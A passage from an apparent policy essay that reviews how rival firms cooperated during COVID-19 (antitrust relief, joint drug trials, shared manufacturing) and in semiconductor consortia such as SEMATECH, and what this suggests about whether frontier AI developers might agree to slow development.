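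In return, they had to let any willing manufacturer take part, keep minutes of every meeting, and give the Commission copies of their agreements. The association or an outside firm would collect each company's data and pass on only the totals. If companies had to discuss sensitive information directly, they would do so in a forum the Commission controlled. They could not discuss prices or raise them unduly beyond any increase in costs.

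The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a similar approach. In guidance of 25 March, the CMA (2020) promised not to act against temporary coordination that was necessary to avoid a shortage or secure supplies, was clearly in the public interest and benefited consumers. The coordination also had to deal with critical problems caused by the pandemic and last no longer than those problems required. The CMA would even tolerate a smaller range of products on the shelves if that prevented shortages. But it would not accept rivals sharing future prices or business strategies unnecessarily, or large retailers excluding smaller ones from joint efforts.

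### Protection in law

A weakness of all this guidance was that an authority can only make promises about its own conduct. The CMA warned that it could not protect companies from private lawsuits, so a customer or excluded competitor could still sue.

American companies could get firmer protection from two federal laws. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, and a company that keeps to its terms has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose. FEMA set up such an agreement for pandemic medical supplies in August 2020. The narrower Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act allows the health secretary to convene companies to discuss developing and making treatments, vaccines and similar products.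 It provides a limited antitrust exemption for those meetings and for agreements that the Attorney General approves.

Courts have also created an immunity. The Department of Justice told the distributors that the immunity applies when an agreement with a federal agency or a clear federal policy compels the companies' conduct and an agency supervises it. This is one reason FEMA's part in the distributors' plan mattered so much.

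British ministers went further and suspended part of competition law for particular industries. The UK government's *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists orders for groceries and dairy produce, among others. To qualify, companies had to notify ministers of each agreement, and the government published a register of those agreements. A company that met the conditions did not have to rely on the CMA's discretion.

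These measures ended at very different times. The European Commission's *Antitrust rules and coronavirus* says the Commission withdrew its framework because the exceptional circumstances had passed.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| US joint statement | March 2020 | No end date given |
| The four US letters | April to July 2020 | One year after each letter, unless the department renewed it |
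| EU Temporary Framework | 8 April 2020 | 3 October 2022 |
| CMA guidance | 25 March 2020 | The CMA later withdrew it |
| UK dairy order | May 2020 | 1 August 2020 |
| UK groceries order | Spring 2020 | 8 October 2020 |
| Other UK exclusion orders | Spring 2020 | 29 July 2021 |

The last date comes from the UK government's *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations) Order 2021* (2021). Ministers had ended the groceries order much earlier because the "exceptional and compelling reasons" for it had abated (UK government, 2020).

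### Did the guidance change what companies did?

Few companies received formal reassurance. In its *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19*, the Department of Justice counts six expedited letters in roughly the first year. The two not mentioned above went to a group of four blood-plasma companies and an association of hair braiders. The department does not say how many other companies applied but were refused or withdrew. The European Commission names only two comfort letters, the second issued in March 2021 for an event that matched vaccine makers with companies that had spare capacity. Companies used Britain's statutory route more. According to the law firm RPC's article *Covid19 health services and dairy granted temporary competition law exemptions and collaboration*, the first register already listed 18 agreements in May 2020, 13 of them in groceries.

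The guidance may have had more effect than these small numbers suggest. The American agencies had told companies that much of what they might want to do was already legal, so many may have gone ahead without asking.

The evidence on timing is better, and it suggests that the letters did not start the cooperation. The distributors were already working with FEMA when they wrote to the department. In three of the four letters (those to the distributors, AmerisourceBergen and the antibody makers), the department noted that some of the conduct had already begun. It does not normally review conduct already under way, but it made an exception because of the emergency. The letters may still have persuaded cautious lawyers to let their companies continue or do more, but the letters alone don't show how much difference they made.

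Medicines for Europe's *Lessons learned from COVID19* (2020) credits manufacturers' contingency plans with a dramatic increase in supply and says that avoiding shortages in a pandemic requires coordination within the industry. That is plausible, but the association had asked for permission to coordinate, and the paper doesn't compare supply with what its members would have produced separately, so it doesn't establish that coordination was necessary.

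Abuse is just as hard to assess, because the Justice Department's summary of its letters and the Commission's account of its own measures do not record whether the companies kept their promises. In April 2020, Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* raised the possibility that close relationships built during the crisis would make it easier for companies in concentrated markets to coordinate afterward. Such coordination would also be difficult to detect, because rivals who know one another's capacity may no longer need to meet to limit competition.

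The episode is encouraging for the convergence prediction where cooperation requires little sacrifice. Rivals were willing to share information in a crisis, and governments quickly made it easier for them. But the companies gave up little. Most stood to sell more as a result, and they did not share the information that mattered most to their competitive position.

### Expanding supply and restricting it

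The authorities were lenient mainly because the companies wanted to supply more. Sharing capacity figures usually worries competition lawyers, since rivals can use them to cut output together and push up prices. The Department of Justice approved the antibody makers' exchange because it expected the exchange to increase output. The European Commission allowed companies to coordinate production only if they raised output, and warned that it would not tolerate their using the crisis as cover for limiting production at consumers' expense. An agreement to slow AI development would restrict supply, at least for a time, so its members could not rely on the same argument.

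A crisis alone had not made the Commission lenient before. After the 2008 financial crash, it was "not at all sympathetic" when struggling companies wanted to restrain competition among themselves, according to Competition Policy International's *EU News Column May 2020* (2020).

Of the four American letters, the pork letter came closest to allowing a cut in supply. Even there, the council argued that the hogs were already unsaleable, so killing them would not reduce the amount of pork that could reach the market. The farmers could coordinate how and where to kill the animals, but each had to decide separately how many to kill. In an AI slowdown, the developers would have to make that kind of decision together, by agreeing on how much to hold back.

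British ministers used a statutory order to let competing dairy companies cut back together. According to RPC, the companies could coordinate a temporary reduction in milk products as long as they were not trying to drive a supplier out of the market, but they could not share information about prices or costs. The order lasted three months.

Without an order of that kind, even a small joint cut could attract an investigation. In November 2021, the CMA opened a case against the ferry companies P&O and DFDS, which had agreed to share space on their ships and run a joint timetable. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter*, the companies had jointly removed only a few underused sailings, but the CMA was concerned that this might illegally restrict output. It closed the case in August 2022 after both companies made binding commitments about how they would run the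 arrangement.

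## What did rival drug and vaccine makers do together?

Drug companies cooperated more closely than the distributors and farmers who wrote to the Department of Justice. They entered their drugs in common trials, developed a medicine jointly and made one another's products. They were also competing for a large market, in which Pfizer alone sold nearly $37 billion of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. This makes them a better comparison with AI developers than companies that were mostly distributing masks.

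### ACTIV's common trials

On 17 April 2020 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a partnership, Accelerating COVID-19 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines (ACTIV). It began with 20 drug companies, eight government bodies and four nonprofits, according to *Overview of ACTIV trial-specific lessons learned* (Draghia-Akli, Read and Hughes, 2024). A membership list, *ACTIV Private-Public Partnership Stakeholders*, shows that the 20 companies included AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi, which all worked on competing vaccines. Another 19 industry partners, most of them smaller drug makers, contributed later.

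The partners first chose which drugs to test. They started with about 400 candidates, as NIH's *Therapeutics Clinical Working Group* explains, and concentrated on drugs already approved for other diseases. Reviewers set aside those that were not ready for a large trial, had little evidence behind them or were already in a good trial elsewhere, which left 39. At least three reviewers then scored each one on how it might work, earlier trial results, laboratory evidence, dosing, safety, interactions with other drugs, and supply. Six went forward. No antiviral scored well enough, partly because different laboratories got conflicting results from testing the same drugs.

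In later rounds, companies and researchers submitted their own candidates through an online survey, and specialist panels scored each class of drug separately. Some reviewers worked for drug companies, but they were supposed to recommend the best candidates even if this hurt their employers. *Preparing better* (Adam, Buchman and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACTIV eventually considered more than 800 drugs and tested 37 of them, alone or in combination, on over 26,000 people.

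ACTIV tested the drugs under 11 master protocols. Each was a single trial plan covering several drugs, so researchers could add a promising drug or drop a failing one without designing a new trial. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* (Lindsell, Shotwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how this usually worked. One random draw assigned each patient to a drug, and a second decided whether the patient received that drug or a matching placebo. The researchers then pooled the placebo patients and compared each drug with the whole pool.

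If there are three drugs and the second draw gives the real drug to three patients in four, a quarter of all patients receive each drug and a quarter receive a placebo. Three separate trials with groups of the same size would need three placebo groups instead of one.

The ACTIV-1 trial used this design for three drugs that calm an overactive immune system. Johnson & Johnson donated infliximab, Bristol Myers Squibb donated abatacept and AbbVie donated cenicriviroc. Because the drugs shared a placebo group, the trial needed hundreds fewer participants. In ACTIV-2, which had a more complicated design, sharing reduced the number needed by only 6%. Most of the comparisons were with a placebo, so a company seldom risked a direct finding that a competitor's drug was better. But for a time, after regulators had authorised some treatments, ACTIV-2 compared new drugs for high-risk patients with one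 of those treatments instead of a placebo.

The table gives some of the main results from NIH's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Prioritized for Testing in Clinical Trials*.

| Treatment | Supplier or developer | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infliximab | Johnson & Johnson | In hospital | Fewer deaths, but no significantly faster recovery |
| Abatacept | Bristol Myers Squibb | In hospital | Fewer deaths, but no significantly faster recovery |
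| Cenicriviroc | AbbVie | In hospital | No benefit |
| AZD7442, an antibody combination | AstraZeneca | In hospital | Fewer deaths |
| BRII-196 and BRII-198, a pair of antibodies | Brii Biosciences | Outpatients | Effective |
| The same pair | Brii Biosciences | In hospital | No benefit |
| LY-CoV555, an antibody | Eli Lilly and AbCellera | Outpatients and in hospital | No benefit on the main measures |
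| Heparin, a blood thinner | Already in general use | In hospital, moderately ill | Effective |
| Ivermectin | Ingenus | Outpatients | No benefit |

Draghia-Akli and colleagues argue that the negative results mattered at least as much as the positive ones, because they steered patients away from useless treatments. They also note that antibodies that worked early in the pandemic became less useful as the virus mutated.

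ACTIV could have moved faster. ACTIV-1 enrolled its first patients in October 2020, and NCATS, the NIH centre that oversaw the trial, announced its results on infliximab and abatacept in June 2022, in *Immune Modulator Drugs Improved Survival for People Hospitalized with COVID 19*. Before ACTIV-1 started, RECOVERY, a British trial that used no placebos, had already found that the cheap steroid dexamethasone helped patients. Adam and colleagues say that ACTIV began late, when hospitals were already running many other trials, most of them too small to be conclusive. They think three master protocols would have been enough. Keshtkar-Jahromi, Adam and colleagues (2024) add in *ACTIV trials* that many experienced research sites were busy with drug companies' own trials. The companies were therefore competing for hospitals with a partnership that many of them belonged to.

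All these assessments come from people who helped run ACTIV, some of them employees of Johnson & Johnson, Lilly or Teva, so their praise for one another's selflessness deserves less weight than their criticisms.

### What the companies risked in ACTIV

Joining cost the companies little. The government paid for ACTIV-1, and several of the other trials ran on networks that NIH had built years earlier to study HIV and other diseases. A company that donated an old drug got a large, rigorous trial at public expense and perhaps a new use for its product.

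Companies could also withdraw drugs that ACTIV had selected, and a few did, testing them in their own trials instead. NIH's list shows that AstraZeneca asked to close two outpatient studies of its antibodies, and that a study of an intravenous Pfizer antiviral closed at Pfizer's request. The Pfizer study enrolled its last patient on 29 December 2021, a week after US regulators authorised Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill. Pfizer had tested Paxlovid in its own trial, as Merck had with its rival pill, molnupiravir.

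Lilly's antibody was one of the most promising treatments in the world when it entered two ACTIV trials in August 2020, so companies gave ACTIV more than just their weaker drugs. But a company with a potential bestseller and enough money to test it had little reason to share control of the trial.

### A joint product from rival plasma companies

CSL Behring and Takeda, two of the largest companies that make medicines from blood plasma, formed the CoVIg-19 Plasma Alliance in April 2020. Their competitors Biotest, BPL, LFB and Octapharma soon joined. The companies cooperated more closely than most rivals do, since they would develop one unbranded medicine together, according to CSL's *Global Plasma Leaders Collaborate to Accelerate Development of Potential COVID-19 Hyperimmune Therapy* (2020). CSL's *CoVIg-19 Plasma Alliance Builds Strong Momentum Through Expanded Membership* (2020) reports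 that the alliance had ten plasma companies by May.

The medicine was a hyperimmune globulin, a concentrated dose of antibodies from people who had recovered from COVID-19. CSL Behring collected about 5,000 units of their plasma in September and October 2020 and purified the antibodies with the process it already used for one of its licensed products, according to *Platform for isolation and characterization of SARS-CoV-2 variants*.

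NIH sponsored and funded the trial. It tested four such medicines, including one from Emergent BioSolutions, against a placebo in hospital patients also receiving standard care (Pharma Focus Asia, *Emergent BioSolutions Announces Topline Data from NIAID Phase 3 ITAC Trial*, 2021). In April 2021 the alliance announced that the trial had missed its goals but raised no serious safety concerns, The Pharma Letter reported. The alliance then disbanded, a year after it began (BioPharm International, *Plasma-Based COVID-19 Treatment Alliance Ends its Project*, 2021).

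The CoVIg-19 Plasma Alliance is the section's best evidence for the convergence prediction. Its members were direct competitors, and they gave up the chance to own the product. Daum's *CoVIg-19 Plasma Alliance Announces Topline Results from NIH-Sponsored Clinical Trial* quotes Takeda's Julie Kim as saying that they had pooled their resources "at our own cost". Still, the sacrifice was probably modest. Few people had recovered from COVID-19 by April 2020, so separate projects would have competed for the same scarce donors. The product would also have been a small part of these companies' business. The medicine failed, so the members never had to decide who would profit from a success.

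### Lending a factory to a competitor

On 2 March 2021 President Biden announced that Merck would help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which regulators had authorised a few days earlier. Johnson & Johnson had planned to deliver 12 million doses by the end of February (American Hospital Association, 2021), but only about 3.9 million were ready to ship (Fortune, 2021).

Merck agreed to make Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine at one US plant and put it into vials at another. Merck said the government offered it up to $268.8 million to adapt its plants. The first $105 million came through the Defense Production Act. Merck could later use the improved plants for its own COVID-19 products or for other companies working with the government, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA helps facilitate historic Merck-J&J COVID-19 vaccine collaboration*.

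Officials said the arrangement could double the number of doses that Johnson & Johnson could make, but Fierce Pharma reported that the vial-filling plant might need about two months to start and the other plant several months more. In April, regulators paused use of the vaccine because of rare blood clots, and American demand never recovered. Americans eventually received about 19 million doses of it from all its manufacturers, so doubling production could have made little difference to them.

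Merck was the ninth manufacturer to join Johnson & Johnson's network, according to CPHI Online's *Merck agrees to support Johnson & Johnson in vaccine manufacturing deal*. This was unusual because Merck was a major vaccine company. But Merck had abandoned both of its own COVID-19 vaccines in January 2021 after disappointing early trials, so it no longer had a competing vaccine.

Amgen and Lilly made a similar arrangement in September 2020, two months after the Department of Justice had cleared both to compare antibody manufacturing capacity. Amgen had also been looking for an antibody with a partner, but it was well behind Lilly and agreed to make Lilly's antibodies if they proved successful. The companies announced no price. In October the US government agreed to pay Lilly $375 million for 300,000 doses of its first antibody, whichever factory they came from. By April 2021 new variants had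 made that antibody ineffective on its own and regulators withdrew its authorisation, so the extra capacity had little time to be useful.

Sanofi also helped rivals after its own vaccine faced a long delay because of weak results in older people. In January 2021, it agreed to put more than 125 million doses of the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine into vials for Europe.

### Pfizer and BioNTech

The most successful partnership of the pandemic, between BioNTech and Pfizer, is weaker evidence of cooperation between rivals because the two companies had complementary strengths. BioNTech, a German company, had designed vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, but it had never brought a product to market. Pfizer could run a trial with more than 40,000 people and manufacture on a huge scale, but it had no COVID-19 vaccine of its own.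 The two had worked together on influenza since 2018. In 2020 they agreed to share development costs and split the gross profits equally.

AstraZeneca's partnership with the University of Oxford worked in much the same way. Each partner supplied what the other lacked, and neither gave up a competing vaccine. Such deals are common in the drug industry even when there is no emergency, and these two also intensified the race by giving other vaccine makers stronger competitors. The equivalent in AI would be a cloud-computing company financing a model developer, not two frontier developers agreeing to hold back.

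### What stayed private

Companies in ACTIV shared data and expertise as well as drugs. Lindsell and colleagues report that one company ran computer simulations to help design ACTIV-1, although it had no drug in the trial. The company that supplied ACTIV-2's first drug contributed internal data and a senior statistician. Adam and colleagues report that companies also sent in laboratory results on how well treatments worked against new variants before publishing them. However, when NIH launched the partnership, it had said only that companies would provide "certain prioritized compounds" and the associated data. Even within a trial, researchers had to keep information about one company's drug from the teams working on the other drugs.

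Four vaccine makers that took US government money (Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax) ran separate trials with similar goals and shared a safety board. Pfizer used its own board. None of the leading vaccine makers put its design into the technology pool that the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up. A company that needed another's factory explained its manufacturing process only to that partner, under contract. Companies also negotiated prices separately, as competition law required.

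In September 2020 many Americans feared that President Trump would press regulators to authorise a Covid vaccine before the election. The heads of nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, publicly pledged to seek authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. This resembles a limit on release, which requires the most sacrifice of the five forms of cooperation. But the companies gave up little, because US regulators had already said they expected that evidence. The pledge mainly protected all nine from the loss of public trust that a rival could have caused by rushing.

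### Why did they help?

Public money explains much of this cooperation. It paid for ACTIV's trials and Merck's new equipment. In the summer of 2020 the US government also ordered 100 million doses from each of several vaccine makers, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Pfizer refused federal research money but accepted a $1.95 billion order that depended on authorisation. A company could therefore finish second or third and still be paid. In the two-developer game described earlier, this would narrow the gap between winning and losing that tempts each side to race. No government has offered frontier AI developers anything comparable.

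Money does not fully explain the cooperation, since the plasma companies paid for much of their own work. They may also have been concerned about their reputations. Drug makers were unpopular before the pandemic, and refusing to help would have looked terrible. The Merck deal brought good publicity when Biden compared it to cooperation between companies in the Second World War. It is hard to tell how much such praise influenced the companies, because they would have behaved in much the same way if they wanted to save lives.

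I think the manufacturing deals are best explained by the helpers' weak position. Merck, Amgen and Sanofi had each failed or fallen behind when they lent manufacturing capacity to a competitor. They gave up little by helping, and idle factories earn nothing. If AI developers behave similarly, those that have dropped out of the race will be willing to help with safety, but the leaders, whose restraint matters most, will have a much stronger reason to refuse.

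### The patent suits

In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic continued. In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to 92 low- and middle-income countries and said it expected companies elsewhere to respect its patents. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States and Germany, alleging that they had copied mRNA technology Moderna had developed years before the pandemic. It did not ask the courts to remove their vaccine from the market, and it sought no damages for sales before 8 March 2022.

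Moderna also faced a lawsuit from Arbutus and Genevant, filed in February 2022, over the tiny fat particles that carry mRNA into cells. In 2023 they sued Pfizer and BioNTech as well. CureVac, whose own first COVID-19 vaccine had performed poorly, sued BioNTech in July 2022, and its partner GSK sued Pfizer and BioNTech in 2024. In August 2025 CureVac and GSK settled their disputes with Pfizer and BioNTech for $740 million plus royalties. Falling behind had made Merck and Sanofi useful partners, but it gave CureVac a reason to sue, because patents were its best remaining way to earn money from its rivals' successful vaccines.

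None of these suits broke an agreement made through ACTIV, which had never required companies to share their vaccine patents. Moderna's promise is a bigger problem for the convergence prediction. Moderna had made it alone, so it could decide for itself when the promise no longer applied, and it did so 14 months before the WHO declared the global emergency over.

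## What did semiconductor consortia achieve?

Most of the pandemic partnerships lasted only a few years, but chipmakers have cooperated for decades. Foreign competition drove them together. Japanese companies feared IBM in the 1970s, and American companies feared the Japanese in the 1980s. Both responded by forming research consortia, in which competing firms jointly fund or carry out research. Consortia usually keep to pre-competitive research, meaning work on shared tools, methods or standards that does not decide which firm's product wins.

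### Japan's VLSI project

Under American pressure, Japan fully opened its market to imported integrated circuits in 1974. That year its computer makers also learned that IBM was planning a new generation of large computers. Okuyama, the president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, compares the shock to the Mongol invasions and the arrival of American warships in the 1850s. IBM seemed likely to have a one-megabit memory chip by 1980. Japanese manufacturers had just finished developing a chip with 1/256 of that capacity, and at their usual pace would have reached one megabit in about 1988.

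The Japanese government responded with the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project, which ran from 1976 to 1980. Its main members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, put its budget at about $70 million a year, of which the government paid 40%. They also write that the government coerced the companies into collaborating, so the project is weak evidence that frightened rivals will cooperate by choice.

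*The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, describes how the five companies and a state laboratory sent researchers to a joint laboratory. The joint laboratory worked on problems all the companies shared, such as how to make finer circuits. But most of the project's research took place in laboratories the companies controlled. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi formed one group, NEC and Toshiba formed another, and both groups kept the work closest to their products out of the joint laboratory.

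By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Many people credited the VLSI project and a parallel programme run by the state telephone company, but Ham and colleagues caution that the project's direct effects are "far from clear".

Success made the companies less willing to cooperate. They could now afford their own large research budgets and refused to contribute money to the government's later consortia. Ham and colleagues report that two big computing projects of the 1980s met resistance from companies, had small budgets and achieved little.

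### The National Cooperative Research Act

The project caused alarm in the United States. In 1980 a congressional committee published Gresser's *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy*, which proposed an American strategy in response and described itself as a product of "the gloom of an emerging crisis". Many Americans thought antitrust law was stopping U.S. companies from doing joint research. Congress suspected the companies were partly mistaken about the law, and in 1984 it passed the National Cooperative Research Act to reassure them.

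The act gives research ventures three kinds of protection:

- Courts must judge a venture under the rule of reason, so they cannot condemn it as per se illegal.
- A venture that wins an antitrust case may be able to recover its legal fees from the party that sued.
- A venture that registers with the Justice Department and the FTC faces only single damages in civil suits.

The first two apply automatically, as the Justice Department explains in its antitrust manual, but the third depends on registration. Someone who wins an ordinary antitrust suit can collect three times the loss. If a registered venture caused a customer $10 million of harm, the customer could recover $10 million plus interest and costs, instead of $30 million. As passed by Congress, the law limits damages only for conduct within the scope of what the venture disclosed, and only in claims filed after the registration takes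 effect.

Registration therefore protects a venture much less than an exemption would. The government, competitors and customers can still sue. The act also does not cover agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results. This exclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to use the act for a slowdown in AI.

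Ham and colleagues count more than 575 consortia registered under the act by the end of 1995, in industries including cars, aerospace and telecommunications. In 1993 Congress extended the act to joint production, and in 2004 to organisations that develop standards.

### SEMATECH

The largest American effort began in 1987. In February of that year, a Defense Department task force found that Japanese companies led American ones in 12 chip technologies and had drawn level in eight more, according to *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The task force warned that American weapons depended on a technology in which the country was falling behind.

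American companies that made chipmaking equipment were in trouble too. In 1979 the nine largest equipment makers in the world were American, but by 1989 only four of the top ten were. The American share of sales of lithography equipment, which transfers circuit patterns onto chips, fell from 71% in 1983 to 29% in 1988.

In August 1987 American chipmakers and computer companies set up SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology). They wanted to match Japanese manufacturing by the end of 1991 and take the lead by the middle of 1993. The 14 members were AT&T, AMD, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they accounted for about 80% of American chip sales, according to Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a critical account of the project.

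SEMATECH had a budget of roughly $200 million a year. The Defense Department provided up to $100 million, and the law capped the government's share at half. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies. A company with $50 million in chip sales paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%.

The members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each. Some smaller companies stayed out because of this. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and elsewhere said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

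SEMATECH did not design, make or sell chips, and it placed no limit on the research its members did separately, so they could cooperate in Austin while still competing with one another. It also kept out Japanese competitors. In 1988 it turned away the American subsidiary of a Japanese chipmaker, although accounts differ on whether this was Hitachi or NEC.

### From shared processes to better suppliers

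SEMATECH's founders wanted its members to develop manufacturing processes together. But a chipmaker's process largely determines how many working chips it gets from each silicon wafer and what they cost, and members did not want to reveal methods that gave them an advantage over one another. Ham and colleagues give this reluctance as the main reason SEMATECH changed course in its second year and turned to its members' equipment and materials suppliers.

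SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, out of a budget of $233 million. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) conclude in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that the programme's original aims proved hard to achieve and that it refocused on generic technology and the equipment industry.

Helping suppliers was easier because every member could buy a better machine without telling the others how it would use it. But the suppliers also competed with each other and worried that their secrets would leak. SEMATECH moved most of the equipment projects from Austin to the suppliers' premises and generally let the suppliers own the resulting inventions.

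The members also tried to keep the benefits from outsiders. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH suspended this rule in late 1991 after strong criticism from suppliers and excluded companies, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before others.

SEMATECH could pay for projects, but it could not make its members treat their suppliers better. GAO interviewed executives from 31 suppliers, and about half were unsure whether SEMATECH would significantly strengthen their industry. Twenty-one said that American chipmakers usually focused on short-term considerations when dealing with them.

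Some members disliked the change for the opposite reason. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing advanced processes and was giving cash to equipment companies. Members could share work on equipment most easily, but some of them wanted process development more.

Congress committed federal money to SEMATECH for five years, then extended it. In 1994 SEMATECH said it would give up the subsidy, and payments stopped in 1996. By then American chipmakers had recovered and Congress had become more sceptical of aid to particular industries. The government had contributed about $850 million, and the members together had contributed about the same.

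### Did SEMATECH revive the industry?

American chipmakers regained much of their lost market share after 1987, and many people credited SEMATECH. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, while paying about $17 million a year. In a survey, one member called the consortium "a key ingredient" in the industry's resurgence. Browning and Shetler subtitled their book on SEMATECH *Saving the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*.

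The best-known statistical study, Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), is more cautious. It compared members with other American semiconductor companies, using a sample of 71 companies, including six of the 14 members, from 1970 to 1993. It measured research spending as a share of sales and allowed for each company's age, usual spending and spending in the previous year, as well as industry-wide changes.

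They wanted to distinguish two ways SEMATECH might affect companies' research spending. If companies had been neglecting research because competitors would also benefit from it, SEMATECH might commit them to do more of it together, and their spending would rise. If they had been duplicating one another's work, SEMATECH might let them share the results, and their spending would fall.

SEMATECH members spent less on research than the comparison predicted, with estimates of the drop ranging from about 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Irwin and Klenow used 1.4 points to calculate the total. The members in their sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991 and would have spent about $2.5 billion without SEMATECH, a saving of roughly $300 million, or 12%. This lowered research spending across the whole sample, including non-members, by about 9%.

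The saving is net of members' dues. If the estimate is right, SEMATECH required no net financial sacrifice from its members as a group, because they got the same knowledge for less money.

Irwin and Klenow's model shows why this was a good bargain. Suppose all 14 members are the same size, each contributes 1% of its sales, and the government doubles the total. Each member then has access to research worth 28% of its own sales. If every dollar of that research replaces θ dollars of a member's own research spending, the member's total research spending, including its contribution, falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4 points implies θ is about 0.09, so each dollar of SEMATECH's research could replace only nine cents of a member's own spending and still save every member money.

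In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang later found serious problems with the study. They obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. When they reran the calculation for one published estimate, a fall of 1.04 points shrank to 0.01. Only 11 of the 71 companies made a broad range of chips, as the members did, and 12 were not directly involved in producing semiconductors.

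Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Their results still suggested that SEMATECH had somewhat reduced its members' research spending, but the estimates were very imprecise and changed with the method and the choice of companies. The $300 million figure is therefore best treated as a rough indication that the members saved money. Flamm and Wang also argued that lower spending does not rule out the first effect, because a consortium could commit its members to some new research while eliminating a larger amount of duplicated work.

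The favourable studies answer different questions. Link, Teece and Finan calculated the return that members earned on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993 but, as Flamm and Wang point out, did not try to measure the effect on companies' own research or the benefit to society. Browning, Beyer and Shetler studied how the cooperation developed and described a "moral community" in which people and companies contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate return. This is encouraging for the convergence prediction, but it cannot establish that the members' work rescued the industry.

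Irwin and Klenow think that several other changes at about the same time may explain most of the recovery. The dollar fell sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition. Microprocessors, in which American companies were strong, became more important relative to memory chips.

The timing also makes SEMATECH less likely to be the main cause of the recovery, because the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, before the consortium could have achieved much. *A Report to Congress*, from a federal advisory council, noted that in 1989 Texas Instruments, Motorola, Intel and other members were already entering or expanding in memory chips, while equipment suppliers remained weak.

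Comparing members with non-members does not reliably show SEMATECH's effect. The members were mostly large companies that had chosen to join, so their results may have differed from those of non-members even without SEMATECH. And if SEMATECH improved machines that any company could buy, non-members benefited too, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

The members' own behaviour is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. They paid more after the subsidy ended than before. Ham and colleagues put its budget at about $160 million a year in 1997 and 1998, all of it private, although some came from foreign companies. Previously, the members had paid half of a $200 million budget. They would hardly have increased their payments for something they considered worthless, but SEMATECH could have been a useful research service without saving the industry.

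### U.S. Memories

Seven of SEMATECH's members soon attempted a far more demanding collaboration. In 1988 American computer makers ran short of DRAM, the standard type of memory chip. After prices collapsed in the 1985 slump, chipmakers had underestimated how much memory computers would need. The *Chicago Tribune* compared the shortage to the oil shortages of the 1970s, according to a history of memory-chip shortages (Ernie, 2016). By then Japanese companies dominated the market, so American computer makers depended on foreign competitors for an essential part.

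In June 1989, IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, Intel, AMD, LSI Logic and National Semiconductor backed a plan for U.S. Memories, a jointly owned manufacturer that would make four-megabit chips to an IBM design. The companies hoped to raise $500 million from investors and borrow another $500 million. Tech Monitor reported that computer makers and other chip users would own 70% of the company and chipmakers 30%. The users would also have to buy a minimum number of chips.

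The plan depended on high chip prices, which were already falling. A one-megabit chip that cost $40 in June 1988 cost $14 a year later. A computer maker that invested in U.S. Memories would tie up money for years and promise to buy chips it might get more cheaply elsewhere. Demand for computers was also weakening.

U.S. Memories found no investors beyond its original backers. It cut its target from $500 million to $300 million but could not raise that either, and at least one of the backers wanted to leave, according to Tech Monitor. The organisers gave up in January 1990, seven months after announcing the plan. IBM licensed its chip design to other manufacturers instead.

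The seven backers of U.S. Memories were already working together in SEMATECH, against the same Japanese competitors, when Time's *No Thanks, No Memories* blamed the venture's failure on American chipmakers' deep-seated resistance to cooperating, even with the government's blessing. The bigger difference between the two ventures was the size of the commitment. SEMATECH cost each member at most $15 million a year in dues, which the government matched. Divided equally, the $500 million for U.S. Memories would have come to about $71 million per backer, on top of the promise to buy chips.

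Antitrust law complicated matters, because in 1989 the cooperative research act did not yet cover joint production. But the law does not seem to have been decisive, since the organisers gave up for lack of money.

The failure of U.S. Memories gives some reason to doubt the convergence prediction. Japanese companies still dominated memory chips in January 1990, but the shortage had eased, and that was enough to make an expensive commitment look unnecessary. An agreement among AI developers could fail in the same way if a few quiet months followed a frightening incident.

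### After the emergency

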